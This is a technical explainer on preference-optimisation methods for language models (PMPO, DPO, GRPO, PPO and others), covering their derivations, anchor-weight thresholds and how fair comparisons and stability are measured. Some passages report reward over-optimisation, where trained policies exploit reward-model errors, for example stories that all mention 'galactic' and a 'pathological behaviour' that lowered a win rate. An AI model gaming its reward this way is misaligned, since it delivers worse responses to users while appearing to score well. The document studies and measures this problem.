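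*Unlikelihood training* uses a different penalty, $-\log(1 - \pi_\theta)$, on each unwanted token. This penalty has a lower bound of zero, which it approaches as the token becomes rare. But *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that it grows without limit as the token's probability approaches 1, which puts the strongest pressure on tokens the model predicts with near certainty, such as punctuation. A comma with probability 0.99 gets a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.36 for a word with probability 0.3, although the word is more likely to be what made the response bad.

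### Success as one minus failure

Abdolmaleki and colleagues presented a solution at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025 and claimed that it could learn stably from negative feedback alone. They call it *preference-based MPO* (PMPO). It keeps the E-step unchanged but writes the target distribution in terms of failures. A response either succeeds or fails, so $p(S=1 \mid x, y) = 1 - p(S=0 \mid x, y)$, and the target becomes

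$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big(1 - p(S=0 \mid x, y)\big)}{1 - z(x)}$$

where $z(x)$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that fail. Substituting this into the M-step splits the objective into two sums:

$$\sum_y q^*(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 - z(x)} \Big[ \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(S=0 \mid x, y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \Big]$$

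The first sum trains the policy to imitate everything the reference policy produces, good or bad. It equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. The second sum subtracts the failures, leaving only imitation of the successes, which is the original M-step.

If we write the second sum as an average over rejected responses and divide through by $z(x)$, the objective for one prompt is

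$$\max_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathrm{rejected}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \frac{1}{z(x)}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This objective lowers the likelihood of rejected responses while holding the policy to the reference. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace $1/z(x)$ with a single constant, the *anchor weight* $\lambda$, which they write as $\beta$. They then add the usual term for accepted responses, with a mixing weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

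$$\max_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathrm{accepted}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathrm{rejected}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$ reduces the method to fine-tuning on accepted responses, while $\alpha = 0$ uses only rejected ones. The suggested starting value is $\alpha = 0.5$ if both kinds of label are equally reliable. The formula takes any number of accepted and rejected responses per prompt and, unlike DPO, doesn't require them to be paired.

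MPO already had a KL term in its M-step, but its purpose was to preserve randomness. In PMPO, the term and the order of its arguments both follow from the derivation. The order is essential because, with the reference policy first, the KL divergence goes to infinity as the policy's probability of producing one of the reference's responses falls to zero. This can offset the unbounded gain from suppressing that response. The usual RLHF penalty puts the policy first and stays finite in this case, so no weight on it, however large, would give the loss a lower bound.

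### How strong the anchor must be

The equations determine how large $\lambda$ needs to be. Every term of the combined objective is a weighted sum of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so we can add up the weight on each response. Suppose people always accept some responses and always reject the others, and that the averages cover everything the reference policy could produce. The total weights are then

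$$\text{accepted: } \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big(\lambda + \frac{\alpha}{1-z}\Big), \qquad \text{rejected: } \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big(\lambda - \frac{1-\alpha}{z}\Big)$$

If no weight is negative, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its weight. If the weight on rejected responses is negative, the policy can lower the loss without limit by pushing their probabilities toward zero. The loss therefore has a lower bound only if $\lambda \ge (1-\alpha)/z$.

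Suppose four responses are equally likely and two of them are rejected, so $z = 0.5$. The table gives the probability of each accepted and each rejected response under the best policy.

| Anchor weight $\lambda$ | Rejected labels only ($\alpha = 0$) | Both kinds of label ($\alpha = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No lower bound | No lower bound |
| 1 | No lower bound | 0.5 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.375 and 0.125 |
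| 3 | 0.375 and 0.125 | 0.333 and 0.167 |

With rejected labels only, an anchor strength of $\lambda = 2$ reduces the probability of the rejected responses to zero. At $\lambda = 3$ the anchor is stronger than necessary, and each rejected response keeps a probability of 0.125, half its original value. At $\lambda = 1$ the loss is unbounded.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues give a looser rule, that $\lambda$ must exceed $1-\alpha$. In their conference slides, the requirement is $\lambda \ge 1$ when all the labels are rejections. Since $z$ cannot exceed 1, their rule is necessary but not sufficient, and it matches the calculated threshold only in the limit where the reference policy produces only failures. In the example, $\lambda = 1.5$ with only rejected labels would satisfy their rule but leave the loss without a lower bound.

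Their default settings are 2.0 for rejected labels only and 0.5 for both kinds. In their language model experiments, they sampled four responses per prompt and marked the two with the lowest reward as rejected, so $z$ was 0.5, as in the example. For this $z$, 2.0 is exactly right, but 0.5 is half the calculated threshold and equals $1-\alpha$ rather than exceeding it.

The combined setting is less risky than this suggests. The labels came from ranking responses in groups of four, so a middling response is accepted in some groups and rejected in others, and its weights partly cancel. With $\alpha = \lambda = 0.5$, the total weight is negative only for responses that land in the lower half of their group more than 75% of the time, which is about the worst third of what the reference policy produces. The reference policy was also refreshed regularly, so the trained policy could move only a limited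 distance from it before it was updated. Stability at this setting probably depends more on keeping each M-step short than on the objective itself.

A single $\lambda$ also causes trouble when the share of rejected responses varies between prompts, as it would with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from real users. With rejected labels only, a prompt on which 10% of responses fail needs an anchor weight of at least 10, so $\lambda = 2$ leaves its loss unbounded. A prompt on which 90% fail needs only 1.11, and at $\lambda = 2$ the anchor is so strong that the policy that minimises the loss still fails 80% of the time. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that the ideal weight depends on the prompt, but use a constant for simplicity.

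Their equations also suggest an easy fix, which is to average over all the rejected responses in a batch at once instead of averaging within each prompt first. The threshold then depends only on the overall share of rejections. If each prompt has the same number of samples, one value of $\lambda$ removes the rejected responses exactly on every prompt.

### Why the KL term needs an exact calculation

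The KL divergence in PMPO is a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible to compute. Estimating it by averaging $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the sampled responses can cancel or reverse the penalty on rejected responses. In the four-response example with rejected labels only and $\lambda = 2$, the rejected term puts a weight of −0.5 on each rejected response, and the estimated KL term puts +0.5 on every response. Each rejected response then has a net weight of zero and each accepted one has 0.5, which is ordinary fine-tuning on accepted responses again. If the estimate uses only the two rejected responses, it puts +1 on each, which outweighs the −0.5, and the policy learns to imitate them.

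PMPO therefore needs information about the reference policy beyond the labelled samples. A language model provides it at every token, in the probabilities it assigns to the entire vocabulary. Abdolmaleki and colleagues take a response sampled from the reference policy and add up the KL divergences between the two policies' next-token distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{v} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<j}) \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

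The inner sum is exact (in *closed form*) because it covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Only the text before each token is sampled. If training lowers the probability of one token, this term pulls the probabilities of the others towards the proportions they had under the reference policy, so the lost probability goes to plausible alternatives instead of gibberish.

The paper lists this dependence as a limitation of its method. Learning from rejected responses requires a good estimate of the KL term, ideally in closed form, and otherwise from enough samples from the reference model. In a robot-stacking experiment, the researchers had no access to the reference policy's probabilities, so they estimated the term from 140,000 recorded episodes, only 40,000 of which were labelled accept or reject. For a language model, a developer needs the reference policy's full output probabilities.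 Old responses and ratings are not enough if the model that wrote them is no longer available.

Even the closed form leaves some sampling error, because the text before each token is still a sample. Beyond the first few words, that text usually occurs in only one response in the batch. Suppose the reference policy gave a probability of 0.1 to a token in a rejected response. Along that response, a KL term with $\lambda = 2$ gives the token a weight of 0.2, while the rejected term gives it a weight of −1. A flexible enough model could then lower the loss indefinitely by suppressing that token after the same preceding text, even though $\lambda$ meets the threshold. New samples average this effect out, so it matters most when a developer trains for many steps on one fixed batch.

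### Should any weight be negative?

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid negative weights in *RLHF in an SFT Way*. Their method, variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR), weights each response by its exponentiated reward, which is always positive. They argue that lowering the probability of rejected responses can make methods such as DPO unstable, and they prove that a loss with only positive weights cannot fall below zero.

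The proof needs little more than the fact that the logarithm of a probability is never positive. The theorem also wrongly places the minimum at a policy that always gives the highest-weighted response. If a prompt has several responses with positive weights, such a policy gives the others a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. The best policy matches the weights. This mistake does not affect the lower bound, which is what matters for stability.

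When the weights are all positive, training can only teach the policy to imitate its samples. Even if every sample for a prompt is bad, no term in the loss pushes the policy away from them.

Du and colleagues are right that a lower bound requires the total weight on each response not to be negative, but individual terms can be. PMPO's KL term adds positive weight for imitating the reference policy, and with a large enough $\lambda$ this offsets the negative weight from the rejection. PMPO can therefore meet the condition while still using rejected samples. However, its default setting for both kinds of feedback does not meet the condition for the worst responses, so the objection still applies to them.

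Conversely, Le Roux and colleagues worry that an anchor wastes the rejected responses. They prove that when training uses samples from a fixed policy, subtracting a constant $c$ from every reward adds a KL term with weight $-c$ to the loss. A negative $c$ therefore acts as an anchor. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) finds the same effect in AsymRE, a method from Meta that sets the baseline slightly below the average reward, and interprets the effect as imitation of an older policy's responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) adds that this imitation discourages the policy from favouring responses whose rewards are overestimated.

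Le Roux and colleagues argue that baselines, early stopping and KL terms all prevent collapse by partly or fully ignoring the rejected responses, which limits how much a policy can learn from one batch. Their criticism applies to the sampled KL estimate in the four-response example, where the rejected responses ended up with no weight. It applies less to a closed-form KL term, which lets a rejected sample change the policy, although a strong anchor still keeps the policy close to where it began.

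TOPR learns from rejected responses without needing a KL term, by reducing their weight as they become less likely. It gives accepted responses full weight, but multiplies the weight on a rejected response by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the policy that generated it, capped at 1. A rejected response that is now a tenth as likely as it was under that policy gets a tenth of the weight.

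RIFT makes the push fade more simply, by replacing $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for wrong answers, which gives their part of the loss a lower bound. If the formula is applied literally, to the probability of the whole response, the push almost disappears for long responses. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has an overall probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, and the push shrinks by the same factor. The push can matter for long responses only if the implementation works token by token or corrects for length. TOPR avoids this problem because its ratio starts at 1 regardless of response length. But neither method has a term that directs the lost probability towards plausible alternatives, so both depend more than PMPO does on having some accepted responses.

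## The baselines, and how quality and stability are measured

Researchers compare an EM method with simpler or better-known methods, called baselines, by training the same model with each. They need this comparison because the EM derivation does not show which method trains the better model. Baselines differ from EM in different ways, so the choice of baseline determines what researchers can learn from the comparison.

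### Fine-tuning and best-of-n

The simplest baseline is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and ignores the rejected ones. This is an M-step with equal weights, so comparing it with EM on the same responses shows whether the weighting improves the results. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, this baseline did not significantly improve a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

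*Best-of-n* samples $n$ responses from the policy for each query and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. This shows how much can be gained from the reward model without a training algorithm. If a trained policy does worse than best-of-n with the same reward model, the training is probably at fault. Best-of-n takes a lot of compute to use because every query needs $n$ responses, and in Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment the gains levelled off at $n = 128$. It stays fairly close to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.9 for $n = 128$.

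*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* trains the policy on the top responses, so it needs only one response per query after training. It is EM with the best-of-group rule. Comparing it with exponentiated weights shows whether the other responses in each group carry useful information. But at low temperatures both methods train on nearly the same responses, so a tie is only weak evidence that the other responses don't help.

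### PPO and GRPO

PPO adds two things to policy gradient. As in V-MPO, a value network, here called a *critic*, supplies the advantage $A_j$ of each token $j$. PPO also limits how far each batch can move the policy, by clipping the ratio $\rho_j$ between the token's current probability and its probability under the policy that generated it. For each token, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_j A_j,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_j, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_j\big)$$

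Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.36 if the token's advantage is positive, or once it falls to 0.24 if the advantage is negative.

Comparing EM with PPO, using the same reward model and KL penalty, tests EM against standard reinforcement learning as a whole. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference between the methods, because PPO keeps generating new responses and also lowers the probability of bad ones.

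PPO is easy to run badly, and beating a weak PPO baseline is poor evidence that a method is better than PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available 6-billion-parameter PPO model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue data, and could not find a prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat a smaller model with no RLHF. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the same model on the same data in *Leftover Lunch*, where it scored 37.1 and the dataset's rejected responses scored 45.4. They also trained their own PPO model, whose responses averaged 17 tokens, compared with 47 for the dataset's preferred responses.

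GRPO removes the critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G} \sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) leaves this step out. With the division, a group whose scores differ only slightly produces updates as large as a group whose scores differ a lot, which can amplify small errors in the reward model. GRPO typically keeps PPO's clipping and a KL penalty.

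An EM method can use exactly the same groups as GRPO, so this comparison comes closest to isolating the weighting rule.

### DPO and SimPO

DPO has the same target distribution as EM with exponentiated rewards. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for $q^*$ to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substitute it into the Bradley-Terry model. The normaliser cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, which leaves

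$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO therefore needs no reward model, new samples or normaliser. Each update raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ with equal weight, which shrinks as the policy separates the two responses more clearly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

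The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 4, the loss improves as much as if the first had risen by 1 and the second had fallen by 2. DPO can therefore make a preferred response less likely, whereas weighted maximum likelihood raises the probability of every response with a positive weight.

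Comparing EM with DPO shows whether it is better to weight individual responses or to contrast them in pairs, as long as both methods learn from the same labels. If EM also receives scores from a reward model, that extra information may explain why it outperforms DPO.

SimPO drops the reference policy. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and asks the preferred response to win by a margin $\gamma$:

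$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. The loss has no KL term, so the scale $\beta$ is not a KL coefficient. Researchers often use SimPO to test whether a method needs a reference policy, but SimPO also changes how the loss treats response length. Baheti and colleagues ran a cleaner test by removing only the reference from DPO. The average reward fell from 58.6 to 52.3, and the average response grew from 67 to 91 tokens.

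### A-LoL, and what is in use in 2026

Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL), Baheti and colleagues' own method, learns from existing responses and treats each one as a single action. A small network added to the frozen reference policy predicts the reward for each prompt, and a response's advantage is its actual reward minus this prediction. A-LoL discards responses with negative advantages, which were about a third of the preferred responses in the main experiment. It weights each remaining response by its advantage multiplied by the clipped ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy.

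If that ratio is fixed at 1, A-LoL becomes weighted maximum likelihood. Comparing the two methods shows whether it helps to let the weights change with the policy. In the main experiment, letting them change raised the average reward from 56.4 to 57.3.

The table shows the weights that several methods would give the same four responses at the first update, assuming that A-LoL predicts a reward of 0.5 and that DPO compares only the best and worst responses.

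| Method | Score 0.9 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EM, exponentiated rewards, $\tau = 0.2$ | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| A-LoL | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, without division | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| GRPO, with division | 1.57 | 0 | −0.39 | −1.18 |
| DPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

Current post-training usually consists of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as the dominant reinforcement learning method and the default in most open-source frameworks. Liu and colleagues note that PPO dominated early large-scale RLHF and remains an important baseline. SimPO is a common alternative to DPO, while A-LoL is now mainly of historical interest. Beating only A-LoL or plain fine-tuning therefore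 does not show that an EM method can compete with current practice.

### What makes a comparison fair

Equal numbers of training steps do not ensure a fair comparison. Baheti and colleagues trained PPO for 2.6 times as many steps as the other methods, and that figure excludes the compute needed to generate PPO's responses. For EM and GRPO, the number of responses that the policy generates and the reward model scores is a better measure than training steps, since each response takes compute even if the method then does not use it.

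The source of the responses matters too. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares methods within one codebase and reports that the choice between fresh and fixed data changed accuracy by about 9 percentage points, while the choice of loss function changed it by about 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites similar evidence from an earlier study, where better preference data brought an 8% improvement and switching from DPO to PPO brought 2.5%. If an EM method gets fresh samples while DPO gets an old dataset, the data may explain most of the difference in their results. Even Li's comparison of DPO with supervised fine-tuning has this problem, because fine-tuning used the dataset's own solutions and DPO used pairs that the model had generated.

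Methods given equal tuning effort may need different settings. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ for both DPO and SimPO, and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. But SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so reaching that margin would require the preferred response's tokens to be, on average, about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's. The loss therefore keeps pushing hard on pairs that the policy already orders correctly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. This gap may reflect the settings as much as the method, especially since *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for most practitioners.

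It is fairer to give each method the same number of tuning runs over a range that suits it. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), for instance, repeated its search over settings for each model size. The methods should also start from the same model. Rafailov and colleagues did this for summarisation, but their dialogue comparison used the off-the-shelf PPO model.

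A fair comparison needs several random seeds, which control factors such as the order of the training data. Li discovered that a bug had made supposedly independent runs identical. After the fix, DPO's standard deviation at 3 billion parameters was 2.0 points, although this came from only two seeds. At 7 billion parameters, the reported standard deviations for DPO and SimPO are still zero, so SimPO's 2-point lead there is effectively a comparison of one run of each.

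Even three seeds give only a rough idea of the spread. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to six times it. Testing many methods also makes false positives more likely, with a 62% chance of at least one in 19 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold. Li used a stricter threshold, and none of the 19 alternatives to DPO was significantly better. But one led DPO by 4.1 points, so the study may have been too small to detect moderate improvements.

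### Measuring quality

The easiest measure of quality to obtain is the reward model's score. It is not independent evidence if the same reward model supplied the training signal, because a policy can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Baldo and colleagues demonstrated this with a 35-billion-parameter model trained to write short stories. One run used only the reward model, and another added penalties for suspicious patterns. The first run finished with a higher reward-model score (12.2 versus 10.9) but a lower score on a separate writing benchmark (54.8 versus 60.5).

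A second reward model is better, but it may share the first one's errors. Baheti and colleagues trained with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model and evaluated with a larger one from the same project, so a policy that exploited errors in the first could also have scored too highly on the second.

The most common alternative is an *AI-judge win rate*, the share of comparisons in which another language model prefers the trained policy's response to a baseline's. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's on summaries from DPO and PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose them only 47% of the time, which made PPO the winner. GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and adding a question about conciseness to the prompt raised DPO's share to 54%.

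The order of the responses can also influence a judge. Baheti and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and kept only the consistent verdicts. The gap between methods still depended on the judge. Against the dataset's preferred responses, the per-token version of A-LoL won 54.7% of GPT-4's helpfulness comparisons and DPO won 41.2%. With human raters, the figures were 49.3% and 47.8%.

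A *length-controlled win rate* is meant to remove the advantage of longer responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced it for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. The method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then estimates the win rate as if both responses were equally long. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that this correction raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. That correlation was calculated across many different models, so it may be weaker between two versions of the same model. The correction also doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for lists or confident wording, and it may remove credit for detail that users would find helpful.

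Human raters provide the most direct evidence, but they are expensive and often disagree. Rafailov and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other on 65% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO at its best setting, and on 87% when one side was much weaker. Human evaluations are also usually small. Baheti and colleagues had about 135 human judgements of helpfulness per method, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, far more than the 1.5-point gap between A-LoL and DPO.

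None of these measures shows whether training has damaged other abilities, so some researchers also run general benchmarks. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* plots the length-controlled win rate against average benchmark accuracy to show any trade-off. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, every method produced a model that scored within 0.3 points of the original on three general benchmarks. This suggests little damage, but the runs were short, and such benchmarks might not reveal duller or more repetitive writing.

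### Different meanings of stability

Papers use "stable" for several properties that do not always go together. One is a small spread in results between random seeds. Baheti and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.8 points of reward for DPO and 0.3 for A-LoL. PPO had the smallest standard deviation, at 0.2, but its average reward was lower than that of plain fine-tuning.

Stability can also mean that the reward curve has no sudden jumps. This describes a single run, and runs with bumpy curves may still end with the same result. Published curves can look smoother than the training was, because researchers often plot a moving average.

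Others use "stability" to mean small drift from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence. Low drift is not good in itself, since a policy that learns nothing does not drift. Rafailov and colleagues therefore plot reward against KL divergence to show how much reward each method achieves at a given amount of drift.

Loss of variety is a separate problem, and researchers measure it with the randomness of the policy's choices (its *entropy*) or the share of distinct phrases in its responses. The second measure depends on response length. Baheti and colleagues' PPO model had a higher share of distinct single words than the dataset's preferred responses, probably because its responses were so short, but a much lower share of distinct three-word phrases (0.55 compared with 0.77). Baldo and colleagues found a more obvious collapse in a policy trained on the reward model alone. Almost all of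 its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

A method can also be unstable if a small change to a setting ruins it. Testing this requires deliberately poor settings as well as the best one. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the early part of training at three learning rates above their default. At the middle rate, a version that divided the reward directly among tokens drifted rapidly from the reference model, while standard PPO stayed closer to it.

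The last meaning of stability is that quality does not decline late in training through *reward over-optimisation*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality by an independent measure falls. A run can look smooth while this happens. Baldo and colleagues also trained a model to reply to counselling patients, and when they used the reward model alone, the trained model's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Reporting only the best checkpoint, as Baheti and colleagues do, would miss such a decline.

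### Four numbers for reporting stability

Chen and colleagues give a useful example of how to report stability. Their method, S2T-RLHF, modifies PPO by dividing each response's reward among its sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with three seeds and tested it regularly on a fixed set of prompts. They then computed four summary statistics for an early and a late part of training, treating lower values as more stable.

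| Summary | What it measures | PPO, early | S2T-RLHF, early | PPO, late | S2T-RLHF, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-Mean | Average KL divergence from the reference | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 0.0052 | 0.0084 |
| Obj-Δ | Average absolute change in the PPO objective between steps | 0.0113 | 0.0010 | 0.0111 | 0.0072 |
| RVar-Mean | Average variance of reward scores within a test batch | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
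| Ent-Var | Variance of the policy's entropy over time | 3.12 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.85 |

Reporting each measure separately shows which kind of stability improved. S2T-RLHF had smaller jumps in the objective, especially early on, but standard PPO drifted less and had less variable rewards. Chen and colleagues argue that variable reward scores do not mean unstable updates, which is a good reason not to count RVar-Mean as a measure of stability. A policy that gave every prompt the same useless answer could have a very low RVar-Mean, so these numbers are meaningful only alongside a measure of quality.

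Chen and colleagues report S2T-RLHF's early Obj-Δ as 0.0010 ± 0.0130, but the uncertainty cannot be the standard deviation across three seeds. Obj-Δ cannot be negative, so the standard deviation of three values can be at most 1.7 times their mean, and 0.0130 is 13 times the mean. It may instead be the variation between individual steps. Computing one value per seed and reporting all three would be clearer.

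Obj-Δ also can't be used unchanged to compare EM with PPO, because the two methods maximise different quantities on different scales, and EM's objective changes whenever a new E-step updates the weights. Researchers could instead use an independent reward model to score responses to a fixed set of prompts, and compare the average scores after each method has sampled the same number of responses. The drop from the peak average to the final one would also show any late decline, which none of the four summaries measures.

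## Experiments with a reward model trained on human preferences

These experiments all use the same training loop. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model trained on human comparisons scores them, and the training program turns the scores into weights or into accept and reject labels. The program uses these to update the policy, which then generates the next batch. People provide the comparisons at the start and take part again only if the researchers pay for human ratings of the finished model.

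### PMPO on a two-billion-parameter model

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO on Gemma 2B, a small pre-trained model from Google. They took 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and trained for about 4,000 steps in batches of 128 prompts. The policy generated four responses to each prompt, about two million in total. The two with the highest rewards counted as accepted and the other two as rejected.

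These labels don't depend on how far apart the scores are, which loses information but limits the harm from a badly inflated score. The wrongly scored response in the earlier example would get a target probability of 0.5 instead of 0.83.

The baseline was DPO, trained on the best and worst of the same four responses. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also ran PMPO on only the best and worst, so that both methods had the same information. They regularly updated the reference policy for both methods, which removes the advantage that fresh samples often give an EM method over DPO.

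PMPO learned from accepted responses alone and from rejected responses alone, but it learned fastest when it used both. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe the result of using both as "competitive" with DPO.

The combined run's extra speed probably comes partly from its anchor weight, so it does not necessarily show that the two kinds of label carry complementary information. The runs with accepted labels only (weight 0) and rejected labels only (weight 2.0) have the same optimum, which would move the average response from the 50th to the 70th percentile of the reference policy's scores. The combined run's optimum (weight 0.5) would move it to about the 76th percentile, so that run takes a larger step each time.

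Abdolmaleki and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the trained model's responses with the original Gemma model's on held-out prompts. PMPO won, but its win rate dropped partway through training, which they attribute to exploitation of the imperfect reward model. The version with both kinds of label over-optimised fastest. It performed well at first, then learned what they call a "pathological behaviour" that lowered its win rate.

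One would expect this if the combined version simply moved faster along the same path. A refreshed reference also does little to keep the policy near the original model. Abdolmaleki and colleagues plot results against training steps. Plotting GPT-4's win rate against KL divergence from the original model would show whether using both labels gives better responses at the same divergence or only reaches the same point sooner.

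The paper shows the language model win rates and rewards only as curves, the reward curves are smoothed, and neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of seeds. GPT-4 compared PMPO with the original model, not with DPO, so the claim about DPO depends on the reward model that also supplied the training signal. The original model is also an easy baseline to beat, because it has not had this training. The experiment is good evidence that PMPO can optimise a learned reward, but it does not establish that PMPO produces better responses than DPO.

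### How sensitive PMPO is to the anchor weight

The language model runs with different anchor weights were broadly consistent with the derivation. Training on accepted responses alone was stable at every weight tested, but training on rejected responses alone was unstable unless the weight was large enough.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues varied the anchor weight more systematically, testing values of 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid figure walk. In each state, they used a learned value function to rank four possible actions and treated the top two as accepted.

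| Labels used | Anchor weight needed in the control tasks | Calculated threshold for a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted only | None | 0 |
| Rejected only | Above 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | Above 0.5 for the best results on all tasks | 1.0 |

With rejected labels only, learning worked at anchor weights somewhat below the calculated threshold, probably because the M-steps were short and the reference was refreshed. With both kinds of label, the next value tested above 0.5 was 1.0, the calculated threshold. The default for the language model was only 0.5. A higher anchor weight might have delayed the over-optimisation there, but with slower learning.

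PMPO matched or beat MPO on all the control tasks. DPO did well when the policy chose from a fixed list of actions, but learned slowly when the policy was a Gaussian distribution over continuous actions. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so DPO's slow learning with Gaussian policies is weak evidence about how well it trains language models.

PMPO and DPO each performed about as well with all four actions as with only the best and worst. PMPO's ability to use any number of labels therefore brought little benefit when a full ranking was available. It should matter more when the data consist of separate accept and reject labels.

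### What rejected examples add in robot stacking

A simulated robot-stacking experiment gives PMPO's clearest evidence that learning from rejections helps. The robot has to arrange coloured blocks using camera images. The policy learned only from 140,000 episodes recorded during an earlier training run. A value function supplied the accept and reject labels for the first 40,000.

| Training signal | Average reward |
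|---|---|
| Imitation of all 140,000 episodes | 24 |
| Imitation plus accepted actions | 26 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitation plus rejected actions | 77 |
| Imitation plus accepted and rejected actions | 93 |

Here imitation serves the same function as PMPO's KL term. Adding accepted labels to plain imitation gained only 2 points, but adding them when rejected labels were already in use gained 16. Giving good actions extra weight apparently did little while the policy was still copying so many bad ones.

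The design makes the effect unusually large, as Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge. The labelled episodes come from the start of a training run that eventually converged, so they probably contain much of the worst behaviour. Rejecting the bad actions in them leaves the policy to imitate the later, better episodes, whereas a policy trained only on accepted actions is not trained on those episodes at all. A language model developer would face a similar situation with a large archive of unlabelled responses and a smaller set of rejections concentrated among the worst of them. The benefit should be smaller when a developer can generate and score new responses at will, as in the Gemma experiment.

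### Earlier experiments that select the best responses

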